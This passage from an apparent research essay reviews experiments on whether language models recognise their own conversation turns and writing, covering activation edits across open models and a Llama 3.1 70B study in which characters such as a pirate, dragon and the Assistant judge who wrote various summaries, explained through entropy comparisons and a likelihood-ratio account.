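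The researchers tested 25 open models. In 13 of them, activations distinguished assistant messages from the other two kinds, and seven of those 13 also claimed assistant messages as their own when asked. None of the other 12 models claimed them. In six of the seven models, the researchers edited eight directions per layer so that an assistant message looked internally like a user message. The rate at which these models answered "you" fell to at most 0.07. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages, though the effect was small in some.

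Small details of the template can greatly change the result. Qwen3.8's template puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed that block and asked for an immediate answer, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

These models can tell which turns in a conversation are their own. Prompting a model to speak as a pirate does not change this, because the pirate also speaks in the assistant's turn. The pirate might therefore claim to have written an essay in a librarian's voice if it appeared in that turn. This would fit the network account only in a limited sense, because the network would be tracking a position in the conversation, regardless of which character is speaking. Li and colleagues did not vary the character, so this is a guess.

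### Who claims the dragon's summary

In G.'s experiment, Llama 3.1 70B played 23 judges and 22 writers. Each character's system prompt contained only "You are" and the character's name. G. showed every one-sentence summary inside the user's message, which avoids the problem of labels. The judge answered "Me" or "Someone else", and G. recorded the probability of "Me".

The Assistant claimed to have written its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and it almost never claimed human ones. But it claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently, so it seems to claim any text it could plausibly have written.

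| Judge | Writer | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

On average, a character claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.78, and no other judge claimed them more readily. The Assistant, the librarian, the professor and a few similar characters mistook one another's text for their own, as did many of the more colourful characters, but the two groups rarely claimed each other's text. Within the colourful group, one character sometimes claimed another's text much more readily than the reverse, as with the pirate and the dragon.

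Each character recognises its own text best, as both the speaker account and the no-access account predict. The no-access account predicts this because an outsider who knew only that the judge was a pirate would attribute the summary containing "Arr" to him. The errors favour the no-access account, because the pirate claims nearly everything the dragon writes. A judge with special knowledge of his own writing should not make that mistake, but one matching texts to a rough idea of colourful speech might.

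The word "you" again causes difficulty for the network account. The same network wrote all the summaries, so a pirate who claims the dragon's text is right if "you" means the network, but wrong if it means the pirate. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether he could tell the network's text from anyone else's. Testing this would require comparing a dragon played by Llama with a dragon played by Qwen. If the pirate claimed the Llama dragon's text more often, he would be drawing on something about the network, and the low entropy of Llama's own pirate text suggests that there is something to draw on. If he claimed both equally often, he would be going by style.

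### Predicting the claims

For the Assistant as judge, two quantities predict the claims well. One is the writer's distance from the Assistant in activation space (the length ‖*h*<sub>p</sub> − *h*<sub>Asst</sub>‖ of character *p*'s persona vector), measured at an early layer. The further away the character, the less often the Assistant claims its text (a correlation of −0.88). The other is the entropy gap,

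Δ*H*<sub>p</sub> = *H*<sub>Asst</sub>(text<sub>p</sub>) − *H*<sub>p</sub>(text<sub>p</sub>),

which is how much less confident the network is when it reads *p*'s text as the Assistant than when it reads it as *p*. Its correlation with the claims is −0.81. The two quantities also correlate with each other, at 0.66.

Neither works in general for other judges. The distance between judge and writer had an average correlation of only −0.26 with the claims. G. then compared three entropy measures for a judge *e* reading a text by a writer *g*:

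- *Own entropy:* −*H*<sub>e</sub>(text<sub>g</sub>). The judge claims text that it reads with confidence.
- *Comparison with the true writer:* *H*<sub>e</sub>(text<sub>g</sub>) − *H*<sub>g</sub>(text<sub>g</sub>). The judge disowns text that its writer reads with more confidence.
- *Comparison with the Assistant:* *H*<sub>Asst</sub>(text<sub>g</sub>) − *H*<sub>e</sub>(text<sub>g</sub>). The judge claims text that it reads with more confidence than the Assistant does.

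Comparison with the true writer worked well for judges close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, with correlations around −0.8. It had little or no predictive value when the judge was a pirate, dragon or wizard, and comparison with the Assistant worked best for those characters.

If the pirate judges one summary by the dragon and one by the librarian, he should claim the dragon's as his own and disown the librarian's, as colourful characters in the experiment tended to do.

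| Entropy in nats | Dragon's summary | Librarian's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read as the pirate | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Read as the true writer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Read as the Assistant | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pirate minus true writer | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Assistant minus pirate | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The pirate reads the librarian's summary with more confidence than the dragon's, because the librarian's plain prose is easy for everyone. If he judged by his own entropy, he would wrongly claim the librarian's summary. He would make the same mistake if he compared his confidence with the true writer's, since his is closer to the librarian's than to the dragon's. Only comparing it with the Assistant's corrects for how hard the text is. The dragon's summary is hard for the Assistant and much easier for the pirate, so he claims it under this comparison.

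An even simpler rule would be to claim anything that doesn't sound like the Assistant, but this can't be the whole rule, because the pirate claims the dragon's summaries at 0.97 and the poet claims them at only 0.18. The Assistant's entropy alone would give the right order in this example, though G. did not test it.

### A test against the Assistant

G. proposes that the network performs something like a likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to decide which of two sources better explains some data. The pirate prompt makes it likely from the outset that "me" means the pirate. As the network reads a text *x*, it compares how probable the text would be if the pirate had written it with how probable it would be under some alternative. In logarithms,

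log [*P*(me | *x*) / *P*(other | *x*)] = log [*P*(me) / *P*(other)] + log *q*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) − log *q*<sub>alt</sub>(*x*),

where *q*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the network gives the text under the judge's prompt and *q*<sub>alt</sub>(*x*) the probability under the alternative. If the sum is positive, the answer should be "Me".

The best alternative would be the true writer, but the network can't identify the true writer. G. suggests that it uses the Assistant instead because the pirate's activations are roughly the Assistant's plus a shift supplied by the pirate prompt, so removing that shift gives roughly the Assistant's activations. Getting the dragon's activations would require the dragon's shift, which the prompt doesn't supply. With the Assistant as the alternative, the last two terms become log *q*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) − log *q*<sub>Asst</sub>(*x*). If entropy stands in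 for surprise, this is roughly the Assistant's entropy minus the judge's, which is the measure that works for pirates.

The best support comes from replacing the Assistant in that formula with other characters. G. tried 22 alternatives, and the Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. It was not always the best, so the claim that no other character can replace it is a little too strong. Its special position would fit with Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant lies near one extreme of the Assistant Axis.

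The geometric argument is less convincing. Researchers chose to measure persona vectors from the Assistant. They could equally have measured them from the librarian, and the pirate would then be the librarian plus a shift. The argument works only if something in the network makes the Assistant easier to return to than other characters, and G. acknowledges that he has not tested this.

Using entropy in place of surprise is also a problem. Average surprise and entropy should be about equal on text the judge wrote, but they can differ widely on someone else's text, as when a reader confidently expects "aye" and gets "yes". Nearly all the cells the explanation has to cover involve someone else's text. G. did calculate true likelihood ratios, but only for each character's own writing, and he compared them with distance from the Assistant rather than with the claims of authorship.

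The predictions are only moderately accurate. G. left out one judge at a time and used the others to set the distance from the Assistant at which to switch from own entropy to comparison with the Assistant. He then predicted the missing judge's claims. The predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims, and their error was 22% smaller than if he had guessed the average every time. This tests the switching point but not the choice of the two measures, which he made after seeing every judge. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of text.

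Most of this evidence is correlational, but G. also steered Llama along its main entropy direction while the Assistant judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. Steering towards low entropy made the Assistant claim nearly all the summaries as its own, including the human ones, and steering towards high entropy made it disown nearly all of them. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised its claims to human text from 0.16 to 0.71 and left its claims to its own text roughly unchanged. The direction therefore affects how readily the model says "Me", which is different from how well it tells authors apart. The experiment included no other characters.

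If the explanation is right, the Assistant has a special role as the pirate's standard of comparison. This does not support the Assistant account, which says that the Assistant has better access to itself than a pirate has. The pirate may be using the network's own predictions quite effectively, which would favour the network account if an outside model with the same prompts could not match his judgements.

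The Assistant's own judgements fit the explanation worst. The Assistant can't serve as its own reference, and no other character does so consistently. Nor does the base model, which ranks between 11th and 19th for judges similar to the Assistant. Comparison with the true writer predicts the Assistant's claims well, but by G.'s own argument the network can't make that comparison. The Assistant may go mostly by its own entropy, as similar characters seem to. But it also reads the Declaration of Independence at very low entropy, and readily says that someone else wrote it.
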